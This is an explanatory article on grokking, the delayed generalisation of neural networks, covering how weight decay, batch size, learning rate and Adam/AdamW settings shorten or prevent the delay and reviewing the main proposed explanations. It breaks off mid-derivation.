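# How weight decay, batch size and other optimiser settings speed up or block late generalisation in neural networks

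## Late generalisation and the training settings involved

Grokking occurs when a neural network fits its training examples early but starts to answer unseen examples correctly only much later. Until then, it looks like ordinary overfitting, with nearly perfect accuracy on the training examples and close to chance accuracy on the rest. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the pattern in *Grokking*, using a verb from Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*.

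The delay before late generalisation depends on the data, the network and several settings chosen before training. Weight decay sets how fast the weights (the network's adjustable numbers) shrink towards zero. Batch size sets how many examples go into each update, the learning rate controls how large the update is, and the optimiser is the rule that turns the network's errors into weight changes. Poor settings may make the delay many times longer or prevent late generalisation altogether.

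### The example: addition modulo 97

The task is to add two whole numbers from 0 to 96 and give the remainder after division by 97, so 60 + 50 gives 13. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 ordered pairs. Half of them (4,704) form the training set, and the rest form the test set. The network receives each number as a symbol without digits or size, so the input doesn't show that 13 comes after 12. The network can get the training pairs right with a memorising solution, meaning weights that fit those pairs but fail on unseen ones. To get the test pairs right, it needs a general solution, with weights that implement the addition rule. Random guessing is right about once in 97 tries.

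In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer (the network design behind language models) on this task from ten random starting points, or seeds. Training accuracy passed 99 per cent after 800 updates in nine runs and after 1,200 in the tenth. Test accuracy passed 99 per cent after 1,600 to 2,200 updates, with an average of 1,840, so the typical wait between the two was about 1,000 updates. All these times are multiples of 200, which suggests that the team checked accuracy only that often, and any single wait could be off by up to 200 updates. The team repeated these settings in other experiments and got average generalisation times of 1,686, 1,760 and 2,100 updates. A difference of a fifth between two settings, with only a few seeds each, may therefore be due to chance.

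The wait becomes much longer with less training data. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, used the same addition task but trained on only 20 per cent of the pairs, with a simpler network that has no attention layers. In their example run, training accuracy reached 100 per cent at update 1,000. Test accuracy stayed near 20 per cent for thousands of updates, then climbed steeply and crossed 99 per cent at update 33,000. The training and test accuracy curves have much the same S-shape.

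### Measuring the delay

These figures rest on a simple convention. The memorisation time T_mem is the first update at which training accuracy passes 99 per cent, the generalisation time T_gen is the first update at which test accuracy does the same, and

delay = T_gen − T_mem.

The 99 per cent threshold for generalisation is arbitrary, and other papers use different ones. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) uses 99 per cent for training examples and 98 per cent for unseen ones, while Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, require test accuracy above 95 per cent. A few points of difference hardly matter if test accuracy rises straight to its maximum, but they matter a great deal if it stalls on the way. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) compares thresholds of 95 and 99 per cent over 29 seeds. In one group of seeds, test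 accuracy took 1.0 to 1.5 times as long to reach 99 per cent as to reach 95 per cent. In the other group it took 2.8 to 18.5 times as long, because it hovered between 95 and 98 per cent before rising further. The 99 per cent times fell into two clusters, as if there were two kinds of run, but the 95 per cent times formed only one. Manir and Rupa's example run levelled off at about 99.35 per cent, so a threshold of 99.5 per cent would probably have recorded it as a failure.

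A network may also fall back below the accuracy threshold after first crossing it. Hampton and colleagues trained 25 two-layer transformers with a standard design for 50,000 updates each. All 25 crossed 95 per cent accuracy, 22 later dropped back to or below it at some check, and 23 were above it at the end. A modified design, which among other changes holds the network's internal vectors at a fixed length, crossed far earlier (at 1,608 updates on average, against 18,368) and relapsed in only 7 of 25 runs, but only 20 runs finished above 95 per cent. Which design did better therefore depends on whether one scores the first crossing or the last check. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) requires at least 98 per cent at three consecutive checks, because accuracy can swing rapidly across the threshold at high learning rates.

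Some runs never cross the threshold. Manir and Rupa leave these out of the average and report how many there were. Five seeds of their two-layer network gave delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 updates and one failure, so the reported mean of 72,000 is not close to any run's delay. Hampton and colleagues also compute a second average that counts every failed run as 50,000 updates, the length of the experiment. In one configuration, where only two of ten runs succeeded, this raises the average from 44,100 to 48,820. The higher figure is still a lower bound, because the other eight runs would have needed an unknown number of updates beyond 50,000.

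In *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024) fit the same S-shaped function to the training and test accuracies and take the midpoint of each as its jump time, which avoids reading a threshold off a noisy curve. They report the relative gap between the two times, T_gen/T_mem − 1. The same formula gives about 1.2 for the average 99 per cent times in the addition example (840 and 1,840 updates) and 32 for Manir and Rupa's run.

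Accuracy can make a smooth fall in error look like a sudden jump in performance, because it counts each answer as either right or wrong. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) showed that even a linear model can produce a delayed, sudden rise in test accuracy. In its setting, an answer counts as correct when its squared error is below a small tolerance ε. If the average squared error is L, accuracy is erf(√(ε/2L)), where erf is a standard S-shaped function. This gives 8 per cent at L = 100ε and 99.8 per cent at L = ε/10. *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization* (2026) contains a related proof that accuracy can improve greatly over a short interval without a comparable drop in the average squared error.

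That can't fully explain how the networks in this field behave. In the modular division run of Power and colleagues, the loss on unseen examples rose from about update 100 to about update 100,000 before it began to fall, so the network's predictions did get worse before they improved. The network also keeps changing after accuracy is high. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) measured the effective rank of the weights that represent the input symbols, which is roughly the number of independent directions those weights use. At the moment of generalisation, the effective rank was 3 to 5 times its final value in one type of network, and it took at least another 10,000 updates to settle.

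### Steps, batches and epochs

Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. Write θ for the list of all the weights and L(θ) for the average loss over the training set. The gradient ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and gradient descent moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ).

One such update is a step. The learning rate η sets its size. Instead of computing the gradient over the whole training set, experimenters often draw a batch of B examples and average the gradients of their individual losses ℓᵢ:

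g = (1/B) Σ ∇ℓᵢ(θ).

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses g in place of ∇L(θ). B is the batch size, and the method is called "full batch" when the batch is the whole training set.

On average, the batch gradient g equals the true gradient, but each batch's gradient differs from it by a random amount, called the gradient noise. The variance of this noise falls as 1/B, where B is the batch size, when the examples in a batch are independent draws (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018, *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*). When the batch is drawn without repeats from a fixed set of D examples, the variance scales as 1/B − 1/D, which is zero at full batch.

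An epoch is one pass through the training set, so the number of steps in it depends on B. With 4,704 training pairs and B = 512, an epoch has nine full batches and a tenth batch of the remaining 96 pairs. The table lists the steps per epoch for three batch sizes. Its last column is calculated for weight decay that removes a thousandth of every weight at each step, as in the addition example.

| Batch size | Steps per epoch | Epochs in 1,000 steps | Noise variance (B = 512 set to 1) | Weight shrinkage per epoch |
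|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 74 | about 14 | 8.9 | 7.1% |
| 512 | 10 | 100 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 4,704 (full batch) | 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

A delay of 1,000 steps is therefore 14 epochs or 1,000 epochs, depending on the batch size. If two networks take the same number of steps to generalise, the one with smaller batches will seem faster on a plot drawn in epochs because it gets more updates per epoch. Hampton and colleagues state their limit as 50,000 epochs, which is 50,000 steps because they train at full batch. In the addition example at B = 512, the same number of epochs would be half a million steps.

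### Adam and the two kinds of weight decay

Most grokking experiments with transformers use a variant of Adam, an optimiser (a rule for turning gradients into updates) that Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Both start at zero and so begin too small. At step t Adam corrects for this with m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ), and then updates the weights:

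θ ← θ − η m̂/(√v̂ + ε).

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Kingma and Ba suggest η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. Dividing by √v̂ cancels out the overall scale of the gradients, so a weight usually moves by no more than about η per step. Once a network has memorised its training set, its gradients are small and plain gradient descent slows down in proportion, but Adam doesn't as long as √v̂ stays well above ε.

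Weight decay is a rule that shrinks every weight a little at each step, with a strength λ. The older way to do this, coupled decay, adds λθ to the gradient before the optimiser uses it. It is equivalent to adding the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, where ‖θ‖ is the parameter norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. (Some authors write the penalty as λ‖θ‖², which doubles the shrinkage for the same λ.) With plain SGD the result is

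θ ← θ − η(g + λθ) = (1 − ηλ)θ − ηg,

so each weight loses the fraction ηλ per step, on top of whatever the gradient does.

With Adam the outcome is different, as Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, pointed out. The term λθ now enters both running averages, and Adam divides it by √v̂ along with everything else. A weight with a history of large gradients then shrinks less than its neighbours. In the extreme case where the loss gradient has vanished, λθ is all that remains, and dividing it by its own typical size cancels λ almost entirely: every weight moves towards zero at about η per step, whatever strength the experimenter chose. Loshchilov and Hutter's alternative, AdamW, uses decoupled decay. It leaves λθ out of the running averages and applies the shrinkage separately:

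θ ← θ − ηλθ − η m̂/(√v̂ + ε).

AdamW shrinks every weight by the same fraction per step. In PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw*, that fraction is the learning rate η times the decay setting λ. Loshchilov and Hutter's original formula leaves out the base learning rate and multiplies λ by a schedule factor that usually starts at 1, so λ values from different papers may not be directly comparable. When the schedule factor is 1, λ = 1 at η = 0.001 in PyTorch corresponds to λ = 0.001 in the original formula, where λ = 1 would erase the weights at every step.

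Truong and colleagues ran the addition example using AdamW with learning rate η = 0.001, weight decay λ = 1 and batch size B = 512. At these settings, weight decay shrinks the parameters by a fraction ηλ = 0.001 per step. With no gradient to oppose it, this would halve the parameter norm in about 693 steps, which is the same order of magnitude as the delay they measured. PyTorch's default weight decay of λ = 0.01 is a hundred times weaker.

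### The experiment that named grokking

Power and colleagues used tables of this kind for twelve operations. Nine were arithmetic modulo 97, including addition, subtraction and division, and three combined permutations of five objects (S₅). Their network was a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters, not counting those that represent the symbols. For most runs they used AdamW with η = 0.001, λ = 1, β₂ = 0.98 and batches of 512 (or half the training set, if that was smaller), and they stopped after 100,000 steps.

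Their best-known result comes from different settings. To show how late generalisation can start, they trained on half the table for division modulo 97 for a million steps, using Adam without weight decay. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on unseen equations barely changed before step 100,000 and took nearly the full million steps to catch up. Any account of what weight decay does therefore has to allow for grokking without it.

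Networks took much longer to generalise with less training data. For the product in S₅, with 25 to 30 per cent of the table in the training set, each percentage point removed raised the median time to 99 per cent accuracy by 40 to 50 per cent, which compounds to a factor of roughly five to eight over five points. Memorisation times stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and, if anything, fell. For some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, networks didn't generalise within the step limit even with 95 per cent of the table to train on.

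The comparison of training settings also used S₅, with three seeds for each amount of data. All the variants used forms of Adam. They included training with minibatches and with the full batch, learning rates of 0.0003, 0.001 and 0.003, and dropout, which switches off a random tenth of the signals in parts of the network. One variant added random noise to the updates, and another added it to the weights. Two used weight decay with λ = 1, one pulling the weights towards zero and the other towards their starting values.

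Weight decay towards zero helped most, more than halving the amount of training data the network needed compared with most of the other variants. Decay towards the starting values helped less, and Power and colleagues concluded that a preference for small weights explains only part of the benefit of weight decay. Noise also helped, whether it came from small batches or was added deliberately, but it wasn't essential, since some full-batch runs without added noise generalised when the training set was large. The learning rate had to fall within a range of about a factor of ten.

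The comparison scored each variant by its best accuracy on unseen equations within 100,000 steps, for a given amount of data. It didn't measure the delay, and a variant that would have generalised at step 150,000 counted as a failure. It also tested only one strength of weight decay, λ = 1, against none, so the results don't show how the effect changes with strength.

Power and colleagues guessed that noise steers training towards flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely alter the loss. In a preliminary check on S₅, they trained many networks for a fixed number of steps, long enough for about half to generalise. Networks in sharper regions tended to have lower accuracy on unseen equations (a rank correlation of −0.80). This fits the guess, but generalising may have caused the flatness, and the check did not vary the noise.

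## Why weight decay favours the general solution, and whether it is needed

Weight decay shrinks every weight by the same fraction, whether the weight belongs to a memorising solution or a general one. The best-tested explanation for why this favours the general solution is that it can produce the same outputs with smaller weights overall. But some networks grok without weight decay, and in several of them the parameter norm rises as they generalise, so this explanation can't cover every case.

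### Circuit efficiency

A network gives each possible answer a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities,

p(y) = exp(z_y) / Σ exp(z_k),

and the usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log p(y) for the correct answer y. Once the correct answer has the highest logit on every training example, the network can lower this loss further just by making all its logits bigger, which raises its confidence in answers that are already right. Bigger logits take bigger weights. Weight decay pulls the other way, and training settles where the two forces balance.

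Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, applied this balance to individual circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular computations. They suppose that a memorising circuit and a general circuit can both fit the training examples, and they call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from a small parameter norm. The memorising circuit grows first because the network learns it faster. The general circuit grows slowly alongside it but is more efficient, so each unit of its norm lowers the loss by more. As the general circuit takes over the training examples, the loss gradient that maintains the memorising circuit weakens, and weight decay shrinks that circuit. Test accuracy rises once the general circuit's logits outweigh the memorising circuit's logits for wrong answers on unseen examples.

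To check that these conditions are enough, they built a simulation in which two lookup tables stand in for the circuits and training adjusts only the strength of each table. The memorising table required twice the norm to produce the same output, and since the decay penalty grows with the square of the norm, its penalty was four times as large. The general table also started with a much smaller trainable factor (0.005 against 1), which slowed its growth. It began to grow noticeably only around step 2,500, and the test loss fell late. When they gave the general table the larger penalty instead, the test loss never fell. When both tables could grow equally fast, the delay disappeared.

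Evidence from real networks comes from one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113 with full-batch AdamW. The memorising networks were trained on random labels, which follow no rule and so can only be memorised. The general networks were trained on large datasets and kept only if the known addition algorithm produced more than 95 per cent of the output. As the training set grew, the memorising networks needed a larger norm to reach a given logit, but the general networks didn't. Results varied widely between random seeds, though, and some memorising networks were more efficient than the general ones.

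### Critical dataset size and ungrokking

A memorising circuit has to store almost every new example, while a general circuit needs no change for examples its rule already covers. Varma and colleagues therefore expected a critical dataset size, D_crit, at which the two circuits are equally efficient. They expected weight decay to favour the general circuit on datasets larger than this and the memorising circuit on smaller ones. A network that has already grokked should then lose its general solution if training continues on fewer than D_crit examples.

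This reversal, called ungrokking, appeared in networks that had learned the whole addition table and then continued training on a small part of it. When that part was small enough, test accuracy fell from 100 per cent to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed perfect. With about 800 to 1,000 of the 12,769 pairs, some runs ended at around 70 per cent test accuracy.

The experiment also varied the strength of decay, λ. Changing λ multiplies the weight-decay penalty on both circuits by the same factor, so the same circuit still has the smaller penalty and D_crit should not change. The accuracy curves for different strengths almost coincided, both for addition and for most of the other tasks tested. In these experiments, the strength of decay didn't affect which solution the network ended up with, although it can still affect how long the network takes to get there. The argument doesn't apply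 at λ = 0, where neither circuit is penalised.

Near the critical size, the two circuits should be closely matched. At least six of 200 networks trained from scratch on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs rose late to only partial accuracy. One run with 1,532 pairs stayed at about 55 per cent for 10 million epochs before climbing to 100 per cent. The results also weaken the idea of a single threshold, because one network trained from scratch reached about 70 per cent with roughly 2,000 pairs, while ungrokking networks ended at the same accuracy with half as many or fewer. Varma and colleagues accept that D_crit is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

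### Three phases inside one network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the algorithm that a small transformer learns for addition modulo 113. The network turns each number a into an angle, 2πka/113, for a few whole numbers k. It combines the angles of a and b with the trigonometric identities for sums, then gives each candidate answer c a logit made up of terms of the form

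cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

Every term is at its maximum when c is the correct answer, and the terms partly cancel for wrong answers. The most closely studied network used five values of k.

Because the researchers knew the algorithm, they could track its growth before it affected test accuracy. They removed the five frequencies from the network's outputs and measured the resulting training loss, which they call the excluded loss. Removing these frequencies does little harm to a network that memorises, but it makes a network that relies on the general algorithm fail.

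They trained on 30 per cent of the pairs at full batch (one step per epoch), with AdamW at η = 0.001 and λ = 1. For the first 1,400 epochs the network memorised. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, training and test loss stayed flat, but the excluded loss rose and the sum of squared weights fell smoothly as the general circuit formed. From 9,400 to 14,000, the sum of squared weights fell sharply and the test loss dropped with it. They call this phase cleanup, because weight decay is removing what remains of the memorising circuit. The sudden jump in test accuracy came during cleanup, after the network had built the general circuit. With four other seeds, memorisation again took about 1,400 epochs, but the later phases came at different times.

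Varma and colleagues saw the same order of events in a run they picked at random. The parameter norm peaked by step 200, the general circuit's logit overtook the memorising circuit's by step 1,500, and test loss didn't start to fall until step 3,500. Their measure tends to overstate the general circuit, so it may have overtaken the memorising circuit somewhat later.

When Nanda and colleagues trained the network without weight decay, it didn't grok and the excluded loss didn't rise, which suggests that the general circuit never formed. So in this setting, weight decay apparently helps the general circuit form as well as removing the memorising solution.

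One of their side experiments is harder to reconcile with a threshold that doesn't depend on the strength of decay. With modulus 53, where 30 per cent of the table is only about 840 pairs, networks never generalised at λ = 1 but did at λ = 5. The researchers suggest that so few pairs are easy to memorise, and that only stronger decay then favours the general solution. Under circuit efficiency, λ shouldn't change which solution is more efficient, but the networks at λ = 1 may have been learning too slowly to generalise before training ended. Much longer runs at λ = 1 would show whether they eventually do.

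### Loss against parameter norm

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (*Omnigrok*, 2022) explained delayed generalisation by the size of the weights, without reference to circuits. They trained networks at a series of fixed weight norms, rescaling the weights after every step, and plotted the training and test loss each network reached. Training loss is high at small norms and close to zero above a certain norm, so its curve is L-shaped. Test loss is lowest near a critical norm w_c and rises on both sides, so its curve is U-shaped.

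A network whose weight norm starts well above w_c soon fits the training set. The training gradient is then almost zero, so only weight decay or a similar pressure still changes the weights, slowly shrinking their norm to w_c. This takes time proportional to 1/(ηλ), which the next section examines. A network that starts at or below w_c should generalise without much delay.

The first test trained a small network to imitate another from 100 examples. When the initial weights were half the usual size, the network generalised quickly with or without weight decay. When they were twice the usual size, it didn't generalise without decay, generalised slowly with weak decay, and generalised faster with strong decay.

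They then produced grokking on tasks that don't normally show it. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarged the initial weights. The network fitted the training images quickly and improved on unseen ones much later. For film reviews, they used 1,000 training examples and initial weights six times the usual size. The network overfitted within 100 steps and began to generalise around step 1,000, though it improved much less sharply than networks trained on arithmetic.

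Arithmetic networks grok from ordinary starting weights, so unusually large starting weights can't be the direct cause there. Liu and colleagues observed that the weight norm of a transformer learning addition modulo 113 rises during memorisation, then drops below its starting value as the network generalises. They repeated the run with the norm held at 0.8 times its usual starting value. Training and test accuracy then rose almost together, so the delay nearly disappeared even though the norm never fell. In this experiment, generalisation depended on a suitable norm, and weight decay is only one way to reach it.

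In their molecule experiment, a network predicting a property of small molecules started with weights three times the usual size, and its test loss still fell sharply at about 10,000 steps, even without weight decay. They infer that training itself provides some implicit regularisation, but don't identify it. Varma and colleagues similarly guess that grokking can happen without decay because gradient descent may itself favour the general circuit, adding to the effect of decay. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), which reviews such results, concludes that the causal link between weight norm and delayed generalisation remains unclear.

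### Grokking from a lazy start

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, found networks that grok while their norm rises. One had a single hidden layer of 100 units and learned addition modulo 23 from 90 per cent of the pairs. They trained it with plain gradient descent, squared error and no weight decay. Neither decay nor a falling norm can explain this case.

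Their explanation concerns how far a network's internal features have to change. If a network's outputs are very sensitive to its weights, tiny relative changes are enough to fit the training set. The network then behaves almost like a linear model built around its starting weights w₀:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀).

The features in this approximation are the gradients ∇f(w₀, x), which stay fixed at their random initial values. Researchers call this lazy training. If those features happen to suit the task, the network generalises at once. Otherwise it fits the training examples in a way that fails on new ones, and generalisation is delayed until the features have changed. Researchers call training that changes the features the rich regime.

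They worked this out in a network simple enough to analyse:

f(x) = (α/N) Σ [hᵢ + (c/2)hᵢ²], with hᵢ = wᵢ · x,

trained on a purely quadratic target, y = ½(β · x)². Here N is the number of hidden units, α scales the output, and c sets how much of each unit's response is quadratic. At the start the network finds linear functions much easier to learn than quadratic ones. It therefore begins by fitting a linear function to a target that has no linear part, and the test loss rises. Only later do the weights wᵢ line up with β, and then the test loss falls. Raising α makes the network lazier and lengthens the delay, while a small enough α removes it. A smaller c also lengthens the delay, because the starting features suit the target less well, but the final test loss can be lower since the network has to learn better ones.

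In this account, large initial weights matter because they make a network lazy. Kumar and colleagues tested this by changing α and leaving the initial weights alone. Lowering α removed the delay in a version of Liu and colleagues' MNIST experiment and in Nanda and colleagues' one-layer transformer, which trains with AdamW and cross-entropy. For a two-layer network, the effect depended on the product of α and the square of the initial weight scale, so doubling the initial weights acts like multiplying the output by four. *Position* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from simplified layered models. It attributes grokking to a poor starting point, and its remedies include larger targets, smaller inputs and smaller initial weights.

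A lazy start leads to grokking only if the training set is large enough for the network to generalise eventually, but not so large that training and test loss fall together. The account also doesn't predict how long the features take to change. Weight decay may help to force that change. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes training that first moves quickly to the lazy solution, then drifts slowly towards weights that fit the data equally well but have a smaller norm. The transition tends to be much later and less sharp without decay.

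### When the softmax runs out of precision

A network can grok without weight decay, but the transformer of Nanda and colleagues failed to. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, traced failures of this kind to rounding errors.

In the common 32-bit number format, adding anything smaller than 2⁻²³ (about one ten-millionth) to 1 gives exactly 1. Once the correct answer's logit exceeds every other logit by about 16, the softmax therefore rounds that answer's probability to 1. The computed loss is then zero, and so is the gradient for the correct answer, p(y) − 1. In the 64-bit format, this happens at a gap of about 36. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse, which is separate from the collapse that excessive weight decay causes.

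Networks run into it because, after memorisation, the easiest way to lower cross-entropy is to scale everything up. In a network with L layers and no bias terms, built from standard units,

f(cθ; x) = c^L f(θ; x).

Doubling all the weights of a three-layer network multiplies every logit by eight and changes none of its answers. Prieto and colleagues measured how closely the updates pointed in this scaling direction after the network had memorised its training data. The cosine similarity reached 0.9 in the output layers. A value of 1 would mean that the update only scaled the weights.

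Networks trained without weight decay on 40 per cent of the pairs in addition modulo 113 underwent softmax collapse before test accuracy had improved at all. With more training data, networks started to generalise and then stopped when collapse set in, which happened later in 64-bit arithmetic than in 32-bit. Deliberately setting the correct answer's gradient to zero stopped generalisation in much the same way.

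They then replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly, equal to x + 1 for positive x and 1/(1 − x) for negative x. Networks with this change grokked without any regularisation, while their weight norm increased substantially. This is strong evidence that weight decay had been protecting the calculation, since changing the arithmetic could replace it.

Preventing collapse still left a delay. To remove that as well, they took out the part of each gradient g that merely rescales the weights:

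g⊥ = g − [(θ · g)/(θ · θ)] θ.

With this rule and plain gradient descent, a network reached 100 per cent test accuracy within 400 steps, without a memorising phase. Each update is at right angles to the weights, so it barely changes their norm, much as in the fixed-norm experiment of Liu and colleagues. Weight decay also opposes the scaling, but only partly. At first, larger weights reduce the training loss by more than they increase the decay penalty, and the network progresses towards the general solution only once the two effects balance.

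With squared error, outputs that keep growing overshoot the target and raise the loss. This helps explain why the shallow networks of Kumar and colleagues generalise without weight decay. But Prieto and colleagues found that networks with more than one hidden layer failed to generalise in the same settings even with squared error, so softmax collapse can't be the only obstacle.

### Slingshots

The division run of Power and colleagues, which took nearly a million steps to generalise, used cross-entropy and Adam without decay. This should have made it especially prone to softmax collapse. Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, reproduced the setting and found a cycle that repeats late in training. The norm of the last layer grows rapidly while the network's internal features barely change. Then the training loss spikes, the norm levels off and the features change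 quickly. Test accuracy tends to jump when this happens.

The likely source is Adam's division by √v̂ + ε, which keeps its steps sizeable even when the gradients are tiny, so they can overshoot where the loss curves steeply. Thilak and colleagues showed that a simplified version of Adam on a quadratic loss is guaranteed to converge if the curvature is below 2ε/η. With ε = 10⁻⁸ and a learning rate of η = 0.001, that limit is 0.00002, compared with 2/η, or 2,000, for plain gradient descent.

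They tested the idea by raising ε. Slingshots became rarer and generalisation came later, and at ε = 10⁻⁵ neither had appeared after 500,000 updates. This links grokking without decay to Adam's behaviour at small gradients. But a larger ε also shrinks every update once the gradients are small, which could delay learning by itself, so the result doesn't prove that the spikes themselves cause generalisation.

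Slingshots aren't necessary for grokking when weight decay is used. Thilak and colleagues reached similar accuracy much sooner, and without the instability, by adding decay, and many of the one-layer transformers of Nanda and colleagues grokked without slingshots. Nanda and colleagues could also produce slingshots deliberately by calculating the loss at lower precision. Prieto and colleagues suggest that a slingshot interrupts softmax collapse before it is complete, which would allow learning to continue. Slingshots don't appear with plain gradient descent, so they can't explain grokking in the networks that Kumar and colleagues trained that way.

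### Other penalties in place of decay

Other forms of regularisation can replace weight decay if they are compatible with the general solution. When Nanda and colleagues used dropout instead, all three seeds grokked with 20 or 50 per cent of the units switched off. Penalising the sum of the absolute weights (an ℓ1 penalty), which pushes many of them to zero, never produced grokking. They speculate that the addition algorithm is spread over many units, which dropout encourages and ℓ1 discourages.

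Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, obtained grokking with a small ℓ1 penalty on problems that have a sparse general solution. A penalty favouring low-rank weight matrices, which are built from few independent patterns, also worked where a low-rank solution exists. The parameter norm often grew as these networks generalised. These results extend the idea of circuit efficiency to penalties other than the parameter norm. Grokking depends on whether the general solution has a low value under the penalty used.

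The strength of the penalty may also explain part of the difference. Nanda and colleagues tried ℓ1 strengths of 1, 10 and 100, and added the penalty to the loss, so its gradient passed through Adam along with the gradient from the training examples. At those strengths, the penalty could easily have outweighed the examples' effect on the weights.

### A model with an exact answer

In simple models, researchers can work out precisely what weight decay changes. The linear model of Levi and colleagues has no internal features to learn, yet its test accuracy still jumps late in training, so such jumps don't always require a lazy-to-rich transition. In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) analysed a slightly richer case in which the strength of decay appears in the solution.

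Each example has a label y of +1 or −1, one useful feature equal to sy, and d features of pure noise, z. The useful feature always gives the right answer, but s is small, so the signal is faint. The model predicts

f = uv(sy) + w · z = θy + w · z, with θ = suv.

A general solution has θ close to 1 and w close to zero. Test accuracy is Φ(θ/‖w‖), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The noise features are large, so their weights w adjust quickly and fit many of the training labels by coincidence. The useful coefficient θ grows much more slowly, at a speed proportional to s. When there are more examples than noise features, and u and v start equal, it approximately follows

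dθ/dt = 2sqθ(1 − r − θ), with r = λ/(sq).

Here q is the share of the variation in the labels that the noise features can't fit. This leftover error drives θ upwards. Without decay, r is zero and θ approaches 1, so the model groks with no regularisation. With decay, θ stops at 1 − r, or at zero if r is 1 or more.

In one experiment, Gning and Dohmatob used 400 examples, 360 noise features and s = 0.01, which makes q about 0.1. Reaching 95 per cent test accuracy requires θ of about 0.83. With λ = 0.0001, θ moves towards 0.9 and passes 0.83. With λ = 0.001, θ moves towards zero and the model never reaches 95 per cent. Decay therefore isn't needed for grokking here, but too much of it prevents the model from reaching the target accuracy. This is a simple case of the failure covered later under collapse.

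Moderate decay also slows this model, though it usually speeds up transformers. According to the equation, θ takes about 3,100 units of training time to grow from 0.01 to 0.83 without decay, and about 3,900 with λ = 0.0001. The remaining error removes the noise weights even without decay, so decay mainly holds back u and v, which have to grow. If there are more noise features than examples, the model can fit every label using noise, leaving no error to drive θ, and test accuracy ends at chance.

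### Which explanation fits which case

These explanations cover different settings, and more than one can apply to the same network.

| Setting | Main reason for the late change, or its absence | Role of weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer on modular addition, with decay (Nanda and colleagues; Varma and colleagues) | The general circuit needs less norm | Moves the network to the general circuit |
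| Cross-entropy network with little data and no decay (Prieto and colleagues) | Rounding errors stop learning | Would prevent the failure |
| Transformer on modular division, Adam without decay (Thilak and colleagues) | Slingshots probably restart learning | Not needed, but brings generalisation sooner |
| Shallow network with squared error and no decay (Kumar and colleagues) | Features change slowly after a lazy start | Not needed |
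| Digit images with enlarged initial weights (Liu and colleagues) | The network starts too large, and so lazy | Speeds up the change |
| Faint signal among noise features (Gning and Dohmatob) | The useful coefficient grows slowly | Slows the change, and blocks it when too strong |

Circuit efficiency and the lazy start fit together fairly well. Varma and colleagues need the general circuit to be slower to learn but don't explain why it is. A lazy start would explain this, because the general circuit depends on features that a lazy network hardly changes. In support of this, lowering the output scale removed the delay from a transformer trained with weight decay. However, a lazy start doesn't explain ungrokking, in which a network that has already learned the right features loses them when its training set shrinks, as predicted from circuit efficiency.

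The parameter norm is a poor guide to what causes late generalisation. It falls in the transformers trained with weight decay, stays fixed in one experiment by Liu and colleagues, and rises in experiments by Kumar and colleagues and by Prieto and colleagues, yet all these networks generalise.

Rounding errors may also help explain a result from the original grokking experiments. Power and colleagues found that pulling the weights towards their starting values helped, though less than pulling them towards zero. Pulling towards the starting values limits how far the logits can grow, which would keep the softmax in the range where rounding errors are small. Circuit efficiency and the change of features don't readily explain the benefit, because this pull doesn't favour small weights and it keeps the network close to its lazy start.

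## How the strength of weight decay sets the length of the delay

Stronger weight decay usually shortens the delay. In the simplest theory, the delay is inversely proportional to the decay strength λ, so doubling λ halves it. The theory treats the delay as the time the weights take to shrink from their size at memorisation to their size after generalisation. Researchers have proved this kind of law for linear models, and it fits one sweep over decay strengths to within about 25 per cent. It fits less well when the task changes, and in transformers with normalisation layers, the time to generalise fell only about threefold when decay was ten times stronger.

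### The shrinkage law

Suppose that a network has memorised its training set so well that the loss gradient is close to zero. Under decoupled decay, each update then does little except multiply every weight by 1 − ηλ. The parameter norm shrinks by that factor at every step, and the squared norm V = ‖θ‖² shrinks by the square of it. After t steps,

V_t = (1 − ηλ)²ᵗ V_mem ≈ e^(−2ηλt) V_mem,

where V_mem is the squared norm at memorisation. If V_post is the squared norm after generalisation, setting V_t = V_post and solving for t gives

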